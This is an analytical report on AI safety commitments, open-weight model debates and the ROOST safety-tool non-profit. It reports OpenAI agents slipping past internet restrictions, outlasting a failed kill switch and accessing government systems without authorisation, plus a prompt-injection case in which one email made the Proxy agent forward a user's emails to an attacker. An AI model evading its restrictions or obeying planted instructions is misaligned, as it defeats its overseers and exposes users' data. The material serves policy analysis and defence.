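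The Seoul commitments did not make Google publish on time. They did give its critics a promise by the company to point to, and Google became more forthcoming after they pointed to it. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Seoul, because the White House promise was more explicit about reports on new models and journalists were already asking. By October 2026 the British government itself was naming a Google model under evaluation. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the minister for AI as saying the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon.

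Other developers have had similar lapses with less publicity. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research without a system card. xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 may be more serious. According to Stelling and colleagues, it came without a model card, although xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. Although xAI could argue that the draft wasn't binding, companies had promised to set their thresholds before Paris, and a threshold can't restrain a company that removes it after a model has crossed it.

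### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the frameworks. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, the company presented it as a new kind of public promise to build or release a potentially catastrophic model only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers do. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

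The new condition suggests that Anthropic made the change mainly because a company that stops alone falls behind while its rivals continue with whatever safeguards they have. A less careful developer might then have the most capable model, and the pause would not have made the world safer. Anthropic had already moved partly towards this view. Under an earlier version of its policy, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

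This is a serious argument, and Anthropic made its reasoning public. Stelling and colleagues, who criticised xAI and Google DeepMind for unexplained revisions, cite version 3.0 as an example of a better way to make them. Openly withdrawing a promise one no longer expects to keep also has some merit.

A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If every leading company will pause only when it has a comfortable lead, at most one of them can have a reason to stop. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also have provisions that depend on what competitors do. Each company's caution therefore depends on how cautious the others are, and the least cautious may end up setting the standard for all of them.

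It is also doubtful whether the new policy fits the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained its change of approach, as the commitments require. But the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for competition. Anthropic would be in clear breach only if it went ahead with such a model, and the revision alone does not show that it has. Anthropic made its own original promise eight months before Seoul, so the summit did not cause it, and signing the commitments did not stop the company from dropping it.

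Seven months later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. His call follows from the same reasoning, since a company that won't stop alone can still want everyone to stop together. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators have permanent access to AI companies to verify safety measures, that the companies agree on common safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with one another.

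Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, and Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which might help the leading companies keep others out. His concern is reasonable, but without a lawful way to coordinate, each company can still use competition as an excuse not to hold back.

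### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026, at considerable cost. After its August pauses over the Hugging Face break-in and Astra, it announced a broader one in September, saying it would suspend other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced this to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On either account, the company was reacting to something that had already gone wrong. Fladgate also describes how an automatic "kill switch" failed on 20 September,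 and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, who leads its policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a committee of British MPs that the company had found the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that he called the decision evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes safety.

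Duff Gordon had an obvious interest in saying so to legislators who might regulate his company. Still, giving up a planned release is better evidence of restraint than publishing a framework, because it costs revenue and gives competitors an opening. The decision also fits the Seoul commitments, under which a company should not deploy a model whose risks it cannot sufficiently reduce. But in the remarks LBC quotes, he did not claim that the model had crossed a published threshold, and OpenAI may have judged instead that it was not good enough to sell.

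The Seoul commitments of 2024 probably did not cause any of these decisions. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework five months before the summit, and would probably have had similar procedures in 2026 without it. The reasons it gave concerned particular incidents and test results. Growing outside pressure also gave it legal and commercial reasons to be careful, regardless of the commitments. On 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for health-insurance statistics.

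By asking many companies to describe when they would stop, the Seoul signatories and hosts may have made stopping seem a normal part of the business, so that OpenAI had less to fear from admitting that it needed to. This indirect influence is plausible but hard to test. The argument for it would be more convincing if OpenAI had cited the commitments when it paused, or if several signatories had stopped work at comparable thresholds before an accident forced a halt.

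TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also told the MPs what they would do if the British intelligence agencies or the AI Security Institute warned them about a model. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would check the warning immediately and could stop training or deployment. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that his company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

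Both men added that they could do this only for models under their control. Other companies host some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own infrastructure, and the developer may be unable to switch those off alone. Keeping a promise to withdraw a dangerous model therefore also depends on the companies that host it, some of which may not have made any commitments at Seoul.

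## The statements arguing that openness makes AI safer

Delegates at Bletchley did not resolve the dispute over open-weight models. Outside the summit, more than 1,800 people signed a statement arguing that openness would make AI safer, and some have since tried to develop that claim into a research programme.

### The Joint Statement

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out in October 2023, alongside the Bletchley summit. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, coordinated it with Columbia University. The signatories objected to the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" of the underlying models could protect society from large-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

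The signatories acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they argued that proprietary technology has the same problems, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. This reasoning is familiar from software security. If many people can examine a product, one of them is more likely to find a fault before an attacker does, and the manufacturer cannot simply keep quiet about it.

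The rest of the argument is about power. If a few companies keep the technology to themselves, everyone else has to trust their judgement of its risks. Mozilla later complained in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that AI's benefits and risks seemed to depend on "the whims of a few tech companies". The signatories also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power further. A large company, for instance, could afford expensive compulsory tests more easily than a university or a start-up could. They concluded that safety, security and accountability all require openness, which they called "an antidote, not a poison".

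Only the claim about scrutiny is directly about safety. Breaking up concentrated power may be desirable for other reasons, but the added competition does not necessarily make developers more careful. Anthropic, for example, gave up its unconditional promise to pause because it had competitors.

The signatories wanted investment in a range of approaches, from open-source software to open science, with three aims:

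- to understand AI's capabilities and harms sooner, through independent research and shared knowledge
- to increase public scrutiny, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
- to make it easier for newcomers to build AI responsibly

None of these aims requires every developer to publish its weights. The signatories admitted disagreeing about how to release open models, which helps explain how such different people could sign the same text.

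Mozilla counts 1,821 signatures. The first names include Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and three people from the French developer Mistral AI. Both companies had released open-weight models and stood to lose from restrictions on them. Commercial interest explains only part of the support, however, since the list also includes prominent critics of the industry, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed.

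Anne Bouverot, who signed as a member of the École Normale Supérieure, later led the preparations for the Paris summit. A French minister also signed, so the argument had sympathetic listeners in the government that would host the summit after next.

#### How campaigners used it

The signatories of the Joint Statement opposed the "wrong kind" of regulation without saying which kind that was, so opponents of a particular law could easily claim their support. In 2024, for example, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, cited the Joint Statement in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The bill concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Yet signing did not commit anyone to oppose regulation. Alondra Nelson signed both the Joint Statement and the civil society statement at Bletchley, which called for compulsory testing and legal liability.

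Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, were more cautious. In a joint letter of March 2024, they asked the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

The Mozilla Foundation also helped economists, including Susan Athey and David Autor, to organise the *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. The economists predicted that open-source AI would bring large economic benefits at very low cost. They urged governments to promote it rather than restrict it, and wanted any measures against misuse to affect it as little as possible. Someone could accept this economic argument and still believe that open models make the world less safe.

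### The first Columbia Convening: what can be open

The Joint Statement did not define openness. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Policy Readout*, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 experts on 29 February 2024 to work on a definition, at a meeting they called the Columbia Convening.

A programmer who has the source code of an ordinary program can read it, change it and rebuild the program. An AI model is more difficult because its behaviour comes from its training data, training code and weights together, and nobody can read the weights as they would read code. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides a model into parts that a developer can publish separately. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

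| Part | What outsiders can do if they have it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Look for bias, hate speech and other poor material |
| Preference data (comparisons of better and worse answers) | See how the developer taught the model to behave |
| Evaluation data and prompts | Repeat the developer's tests and find gaps in them |
| Training code | Train the model on other data and compare methods |
| Final weights | Run and adapt the model, and study its inner workings |
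| Weights saved during training | Study how the model changed as it learned |

Many developers publish only a model's final weights, but the Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with the full training data, the code and more than 500 sets of weights saved during training. Researchers can use this material to investigate where a model's faults came from, which is much harder with the final weights alone.

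Basdevant and colleagues also distinguished an open model from an open system. A chatbot runs on hardware and supporting software, and its developer may add a user interface, instructions and a filter for harmful content. Any of these can be open or closed, and each has its own documentation, licence and safeguards. They considered safety measures a feature of the whole system rather than of the model.

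Previous researchers had described openness as a scale, a score or a simple yes or no. The Convening's framework can accommodate all three because Basdevant and colleagues deliberately set no minimum that a model had to meet. That made agreement easier among participants from companies, laboratories and campaign groups. It also meant that a company could still call a model open because of whichever part it had chosen to publish.

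### The second Convening: a programme for safety

The second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, moved from defining openness to using it for safety. More than 45 people took part, from companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and from universities, civil society groups and the US AI Safety Institute. Twelve of them had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper.

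The French government's summit team co-sponsored the meeting and France's AI minister gave the closing remarks, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the meeting's recommendations "informed" the Paris summit. This is plausible, given the French involvement, but it is the organisers' own assessment. The clearest link is ROOST, the non-profit for open-source safety software that launched in Paris, since Columbia and Mozilla helped to found it.

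The participants produced a research agenda, a map of safety tools and a map of content filters. The agenda has five priorities.

| Priority | What participants wanted to find out | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Public participation | Where affected communities could usefully contribute to safety work | Few ways for the people most affected by AI to take part |
| Content filters | How to make filters that developers can adapt and control | Poor coverage of languages, speech and video |
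| Safety tools | What exists for each stage of development, and what is missing | Duplicate or incompatible tools, and few for monitoring a model in use |
| AI agents | What safeguards a system needs when it acts for its user | Weak protection against hidden instructions and harmful combinations of actions |
| Definitions of harm | What governments and large companies leave out | Too little attention to people who never use a system but suffer from its decisions |

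#### Tools for developers

The map of tools is meant for developers building products on open models. Companies that provide closed models over the internet usually include some safety measures, but a developer who downloads an open model may have to find and assemble these separately.

François and colleagues sorted the available tools by type of harm and stage of work, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. They found no open test for evaluating models on child safety. Existing detection tools mostly compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so they miss new or AI-generated images. Researchers cannot easily fill this gap by sharing data, because possessing such material is illegal in many countries. This limits openness, and the participants recognised that developers would need trusted access to closed resources.

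François and colleagues found no benchmarks for how well AI systems handle personal data. They also found that most training-time defences against attacks that trick a model into ignoring its rules were still research projects. They cite a review of an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, in which many entries used faulty or discredited methods. A longer list of free tools would therefore not be enough to make developers' products safer.

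#### Content filters

A content filter is usually a second, often smaller model that checks what a user sends to the main model and what the main model sends back. It needs to be fast, and a developer must decide how strict to make it, because a stricter filter blocks more harmful material but also more harmless requests.

The comparison by François and colleagues covers 20 filters. Thirteen worked only in English, only one handled images as well as text, and 18 produced decisions without explanations. Only four were released with their training data as well as their weights, so even tools made for the open community were often only partly open.

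These gaps can harm the people a filter should protect. Early versions of Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". Those words had often appeared in abusive messages in its training data. Researchers later found that it also rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Participants wanted filters that developers could adjust, common ways of reporting how well filters work, and a practical "cookbook" for choosing and installing them.

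#### Agents

Filters are less useful for agents, which book travel, change files or move money instead of only producing text. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that can view balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each ability seems harmless, but the agent could combine them to make three transfers of $9,999 in the middle of the night, when a single transfer of $30,000 would have set off an alarm. A safeguard that checks one action at a time would miss this, so they recommend checking the whole sequence, perhaps with a second AI system.

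Attackers can also hide instructions in the websites and emails that agents read. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the paper, tested Proxy, a web agent from the company Convergence. He found that a single malicious email could make it summarise all of a user's emails and send them to the attacker. According to the paper, Proxy had no defences against this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had built some into their agents.

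#### What the programme left out

François and colleagues focused on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill. They left sophisticated attacks for later work and deliberately excluded most of the model training process. They argue that debates about openness focus too much on malicious users, while careless deployment and ordinary mistakes cause many of today's problems. One of their examples is hospital transcription software that invents medical treatments.

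This was a sensible choice for a meeting about practical tools, but it meant the programme barely dealt with the catastrophic misuse that had worried governments at Bletchley. The second Convening showed how openness could make ordinary products safer, but did not settle whether publishing the most capable models would be safe.

### What outsiders can find, and who can fix it

Good evidence supports the Joint Statement's claim about scrutiny. Some safety research is possible only with a model's weights. For example, Google's Gemma Scope gave researchers tools for breaking down the internal activity of the company's open Gemma models into features that people may be able to interpret. Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. François and colleagues cite work that did this and reported an 18 per cent improvement on a test of truthfulness.

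More limited access, such as to a filter's probability scores, can help too. Researchers need these scores, as well as the filter's final answers, to measure how well it separates harmful from harmless text. François and colleagues point out that some commercial services, including GPT-4's, did not supply the scores needed for standard measurements.

But outsiders often find serious faults without the weights. Kapoor needed only to use Proxy, and researchers discovered Perspective's problem with German by sending it text. These cases support access for independent testers, which a company can grant without publishing anything. The Joint Statement treats openness, transparency and broad access almost as one thing, although someone could favour transparency and broad access but oppose publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

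Supporters of open weights reasonably answer that a company that grants access can also refuse it, limit what testers may do or withdraw permission after an embarrassing result. None of the safety frameworks that SaferAI assessed included a promise not to do so, and researchers with their own copy of the weights don't need one. A law giving independent testers a right of access could achieve much the same for closed models, but the companies would then have to accept it.

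Finding a fault is also useful only if someone can repair it. François and colleagues compare open models with open-source security tools, which help both attackers and defenders. They quote officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who say security experts generally believe that these tools help defenders more and that attackers would often obtain them anyway.

The comparison is weaker for repairs. When someone finds a fault in an open-source web browser, the developers publish a correction, and most users want to install it. If someone finds that an open model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the advice will keep the old one. Protection then has to come from defences outside the model, and defences against a new pathogen take far longer to prepare than a software update.

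Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, explain more generally why publication may not have the intended effect. They distinguish between what a developer releases, what other people can then do with it, and what good results. A release may not enable people to do more, or what they do may bring no benefit. For example, a licence may allow everyone to modify a model, but few people can if modifying it requires very expensive computers.

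Paris and Rismani illustrate this with an imaginary language model for speakers of a minority dialect. Its developer publishes the weights, code and data so that the community can adapt the model to its needs. The community may still lack money or expertise, or may not know that "open source" means it can change the model. It may also adapt the model at first but later find it too expensive to maintain. Paris and Rismani borrow this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and institutions interact.

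Their point applies equally to safety. Publishing weights makes a model safer only if somebody has the skill, time and computing power to test them and a way to report what they find, and the developer is willing to act on it. Even a model with thousands of downloads may have had very little serious scrutiny.

### The case against releasing weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, recognises that open-weight models benefit researchers and people with few resources. It also warns that users can run these models where nobody monitors them.

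This makes it more serious that developers cannot recall the weights and that users can remove the safeguards. When someone repeatedly asks a closed model for help with a weapon, the company may notice and close the account. If the same person runs an open model on a private computer, nobody else sees the requests, and the system has filters only if that person wants them.

Other people can also alter an open model and pass it on. The creators of PoisonGPT demonstrated this by changing a model to spread false information and uploading it to Hugging Face. But François and colleagues note that the sellers of FraudGPT and WormGPT, which were advertised for cybercrime, reportedly claimed abilities that the models did not have.

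#### The reply that safety depends on the system

Participants at both Convenings replied that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. If a user asks for an urgent message from a bank, the model cannot detect whether the user works there or is planning a fraud. Email providers, banks and the police may be better placed than the model's developer to stop the fraud. On this view, governments should focus on the points where harm happens rather than expect a model to detect every bad intention.

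This argument is persuasive for the many harms that depend on context, and it explains why a hospital can use an open model safely if it adds suitable filters, tests and human checks. But it does not show that the model itself makes no difference. The user who downloads a model also controls the system around it, so a malicious user can leave out every safeguard. The model's capabilities then matter a great deal if society's other defences are weak, as they may be against a new biological weapon.

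#### The reply that only added risk counts

Supporters of openness also argue that critics should measure marginal risk: how much danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines or textbooks. Basdevant and colleagues summarise a method from the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others for doing this. Applied to biological weapons, its six steps would be:

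1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and at what stage the model would help.
2. Estimate how likely such an attack is without open models.
3. Identify existing defences, such as controls on laboratory materials.
4. Look for evidence of how much help an open model adds.
5. Judge how difficult it would be to strengthen the defences against this additional help.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

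This is a better way to argue than listing harms a model might cause. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", which introduced the method in February 2024, found that many studies of open models' risks lacked evidence for some of the steps. Critics of open models had often shown that a model could produce dangerous information, but not that it gave people more help than they could get elsewhere.

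A lack of evidence in 2024 is little guide to the risks of 2026 models, however, and the method has a weakness that better evidence would not remove. Each new open model becomes part of what is already available, so if every release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each may pass the test while the total danger grows considerably. The result also depends on the baseline. Working safeguards limit the help people can get from a closed model, so compared with that model, an open one of equal ability may add a lot of risk.

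OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a few testers. Such a restriction protects others only until someone releases the weights of a comparable model. François and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper that open models performed nearly as well as the leading closed ones. If the gap is small, restricting a closed model gives defenders only a little time to prepare. Supporters of openness may conclude that the restriction achieves little, while their opponents may conclude that the next open release needs restricting as well. The two sides disagree about how much harm the additional access would do, so measuring the gap would not settle which of them is right.

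The argument for openness is therefore strongest for tests, safety tools, documentation and research methods, which many people can check and improve once they are published, usually with little risk of helping an attacker. Smaller or older models are often suitable for release too, because researchers can learn from them and similar abilities are already available elsewhere. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of safety first if the model might give new help with mass-casualty weapons. The Joint Statement does not address that case separately, and its signatories, who held different views on releasing models, might not have been able to agree on it.

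### Openness in New Delhi

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, openness had become much more popular with governments, though they less often presented it as a safety measure. The *AI Openness Report* (2026) from OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology, describes dozens of events on open source and related subjects, with support from representatives of India, France, the United States and Britain. The report contrasts this with Bletchley, where it says very few delegations mentioned open source, although it gives two different accounts of which ones did.

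In 2023 Mozilla had presented openness mainly as a route to safety, but before the New Delhi summit it put national independence first. Mozilla (2026) called open source "the path to both economic and digital sovereignty". Its president, Mark Surman, said that countries could go on renting AI from a few global corporations or take back control. Mozilla still argued that people could inspect open systems and govern them in the public interest.

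The governments made a similar choice in their declaration. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they wrote under "Economic Growth and Social Good" that open-source applications can, "where appropriate", help AI spread and adapt to different sectors. They did not mention these applications in the passage on secure and trusted AI. They thus endorsed openness as a way to get more people using AI, without taking a position on whether it makes AI safer.

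Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the most prominent speaker to warn that very capable open-source biology models could help people create new pathogens. He called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenUK attributed his position to self-interest, since free models could take business from OpenAI, and recalled his saying a year earlier that the company was "on the wrong side of history" on open source. Altman does have a commercial interest, but that does not make him wrong about pathogens. Several of the Joint Statement's signatories also had a commercial interest in the policy they supported.

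#### Complaints of open washing

"Open washing" means calling a product open when its terms do not allow what people expect of an open product. OpenUK found that speakers in New Delhi used phrases such as "open source", "open weights" and "digital public good" almost interchangeably, though some of these phrases have established definitions.

Its main example was Sarvam AI, an Indian developer with about $24 million in government funding. In 2025 the government had said that Sarvam's models would be open source. When Sarvam launched two language models at the summit on 18 February, announcements and press reports called them open source. But the licence required written permission for any commercial use. Under the long-established definition of open-source software, anyone may use a program for any purpose, so the models did not qualify. OpenUK did not think they qualified as open-weight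 models either.

Sarvam planned to release the models again a week later, this time with open weights. If it did, the mistake caused little practical harm, but it could have mattered to anyone who relied on the announcement. For instance, a company that tests AI systems for paying customers might have needed Sarvam's permission to examine the models, although independent scrutiny is supposed to be one of the main advantages of openness. The first Columbia Convening's framework would have made the difference clear because it separates a model's licence from access to its weights, but two years later politicians and journalists were still using the same word for both.

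In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) welcomed the declaration's recognition of open source but found no concrete commitments to support it. Both work with the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open information. They feared that governments would use the language of openness to justify a system in which volunteers and poorer countries supply software, data and testing that large companies use for free.

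Chandrasekhar and Ávila also challenge the Joint Statement's argument about power. Anyone can copy an open model, but the largest companies own most of the data centres and the popular applications, so they may gain more from free software than their smaller rivals. Chandrasekhar and Ávila want governments to pay for the maintenance of open-source software, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does, and to give the communities that produce shared resources a say in how others use them. They point to new licences that require users to contribute money or infrastructure in return.

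## Shared safety tools and the funds behind them

Governments, companies and foundations launched several bodies at the Paris and New Delhi summits to supply free AI resources to people who could not pay for their own. ROOST, a non-profit for open-source online-safety software, is the easiest to judge because it publishes its code, its plans and the names of some users.

### Why small platforms lack safety software

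Any service that lets people post messages or pictures will eventually have to deal with fraud, threats and images of child abuse. Large companies employ engineers to build software that finds this material and moderators to review it. Smaller ones often can't afford commercial products and don't have the engineers to write their own, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. The social network Bluesky, quoted in François's *Launching ROOST*, said that matching the protections of established companies takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars".

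A platform that buys its safety software can also lose access to it suddenly. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) describes Smyte, a start-up that scanned customers' websites for abuse and spam. Twitter bought it in 2018 and cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the deal. One customer, the chat service Discord, had to build its own system. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, noticed that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things without sharing them. Engineers who had worked on safety at several companies told ROOST's founders that they had started from scratch in every job.

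Platformer compares this with computer security in the 1980s, when most companies wrote their own defences. Free programs such as OpenSSL, which encrypts data sent over the internet, later spared them much of that work.

### ROOST's founders, money and governance

ROOST launched in Paris on 10 February 2025, after preparatory work at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Its founding partners are four technology companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox), the former head of Google Eric Schmidt, and four philanthropic organisations (the Knight Foundation, the AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute).

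On the day of its launch, ROOST said it had raised "more than $27 million" for its first four years (*Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative*, 2025). Its president, Camille François, gave the figure as $28 million shortly afterwards. The two figures are compatible and come to about $7 million a year. Neither announcement gave each partner's contribution. ROOST's spending is harder to find than the amount it has raised. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) lists the year's releases but not their cost.

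ROOST's *Meet Our Team* names ten directors. Two of them, Smith of Discord and Vincent Courson of Google, work for companies that fund ROOST. Smith is co-chair with Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation. The other directors include Mark Surman of Mozilla and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. ROOST has since announced three more directors, including Maria Ressa. A separate committee guides the software's technical direction. Its eight members include one each from Roblox, Discord and OpenAI, and the member from Roblox is a co-chair.

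ROOST only makes the tools, and each platform writes its own rules about what people may post. This lets services with very different standards use the same software and keeps ROOST out of most arguments about free speech.

### From a reported image to a legal report

ROOST has two main programs. Coop, which it acquired from the company Cove, helps people review doubtful content and act on it. Osprey, which Discord wrote and donated, looks for suspicious behaviour across many accounts.

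Suppose someone using a small messaging app reports a picture as showing child sexual abuse. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* and *Coop User Guide*, both written before version 1.0, explain how Coop would handle the report.

#### Detection and rules

Coop first checks whether the picture is already known by passing it to Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, an open-source program from Meta. The program calculates a "hash", a string of characters that identifies the picture, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. A match is strong evidence of abuse, but a new picture has no hash on file. Coop can therefore also send the picture to a classifier, a model such as Google's that estimates how likely the picture is to show abuse.

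The platform's rules then determine where the picture goes. A platform might send all matches and high scores to a child-safety queue, and less certain cases to a general one. In this example, the person who reported the picture gave child abuse as the reason, so Coop puts it in the child-safety queue regardless of the classifier's score. For less serious matters, a rule can act automatically, for example by deleting any post that contains a banned term.

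Classifiers make too many mistakes for platforms to rely on them alone. Roblox has published a model that checks voice chat for rule-breaking. It catches 61 per cent of violations while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless speech, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* (2026). If 100 out of 100,000 recordings broke the rules, the model would find 61 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to review the flagged recordings, or the platform would punish many more innocent users than guilty ones.

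#### Human review and the decision

Coop normally gives reviewers the oldest case first and prevents two people from receiving the same one. In a child-safety case, it collects everything the suspected user has posted into a single file, so that the platform sends one full report instead of dozens of fragments. This is intrusive if the accusation is false, which is a good reason to restrict these files to certain staff, as Coop does. To make the work less distressing, Coop can blur pictures, remove their colour and mute videos.

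The reviewer can dismiss the case, move it to another queue or choose an action such as deleting the picture or banning the user. Coop then sends an instruction to the platform, whose own code carries out the action. Coop has no undo button, so a platform that wants to be able to lift a ban must set this up as a separate action.

#### The legal report and the appeal

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. The reviewer classifies each picture and the type of incident, and Coop then assembles the report and sends it with the files. Coop can also retrieve the suspect's email and IP addresses from the platform's server, but the platform has to build this connection. Reports without these details may be of little use to investigators. According to ROOST, more than 8 per cent of the technology industry's reports in 2024 contained too little information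 for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened or which police force to contact. Version 1.0 of Coop includes IP addresses automatically.

Coop files no report if the platform has already deleted every picture in the case. After a successful report, Coop can alert the platform to preserve its records, but the platform must arrange the storage. American law may require it to keep the records for a year.

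The banned user may appeal, perhaps because the picture was an innocent family photograph. The platform can send the appeal to Coop, where a moderator upholds or overturns the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many platforms to offer such appeals.

| Step | What ROOST's software does | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Coop connects to fingerprint matching and classifiers; Osprey looks for patterns of behaviour | NCMEC's fingerprints; classifiers from Google, OpenAI and others |
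| Rules | Coop and Osprey apply them | The platform's policy |
| Human review | Coop organises the queues and shows the context | Trained reviewers |
| Decision | Coop records it and notifies the platform | Code that deletes posts or bans users |
| Legal report | Coop assembles it and sends it to NCMEC | Registration with NCMEC, details of the user and storage of records |
| Appeal | Coop presents it to a moderator | A way for users to submit it |

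Osprey would be more useful against a group of abusers than against a single picture. For example, it could use a rule to find new accounts that all contact the same children. But Osprey and Coop still worked separately when Coop 1.0 came out. ROOST was trying to connect them so that reviewers in Coop could see Osprey's warnings and their decisions could improve Osprey's rules.

ROOST depends on others most for detection. In its plans of May 2026, it said that it was not creating new detection methods itself, although it called detecting previously unseen abuse images an urgent need. Its plans for the second half of the year included developing such methods with partners. In November, OpenAI offered a classifier for unseen abuse images through Coop. The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply, and OpenAI approves only those able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC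 (ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026)).

Requiring approval for access is sensible, because an abuser with unrestricted use of the classifier could test which pictures it misses. It also means Coop is less open than its description suggests. Anyone can inspect the program that moves a case from one step to the next, but not the fingerprints that often determine whether a case is opened.

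### Releases and users

ROOST announced both programs in July 2025. The first version of Osprey came out in October, and the first version of Coop in February 2026. Coop 1.0, which ROOST considers ready for everyday use by platforms of any size, followed in June.

ROOST also distributes safety models that other organisations have built. The best known is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with ROOST's help in 2025. A platform supplies a written policy and the model checks content against it, so the platform can change its rules without training a new classifier. By late 2026 the collection also contained models from Roblox, the French developer Mistral and several smaller companies.

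ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* names Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix as users of Osprey. The program processes more than 50 million events a day, such as posts and logins, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. Discord wrote Osprey, so its own use of the program is little evidence of demand for shared tools. Bluesky's use supports ROOST's case better because Bluesky adopted a program written by another company, as ROOST hopes many others will.

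The code repository for ROOST's *Coop* listed three users in August 2026: the messaging platform Kyodo, the software company Notion, and Musubi, which also runs Coop for customers who don't want to operate it themselves. That is a small number for software intended for the whole internet, even for a recent release, though there may be other users, since anyone can use the program without telling ROOST.

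Kyodo is the kind of small company ROOST was meant to help. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the company set up Coop in a few days and pays $260 a month to run it, 60 per cent less than the alternatives would have cost. In the first two weeks, Kyodo found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. Another user, which ROOST does not name, estimates that it has cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. These figures come from ROOST's publicity, which would naturally feature its most satisfied users, but they suggest that cost was an obstacle for some platforms.

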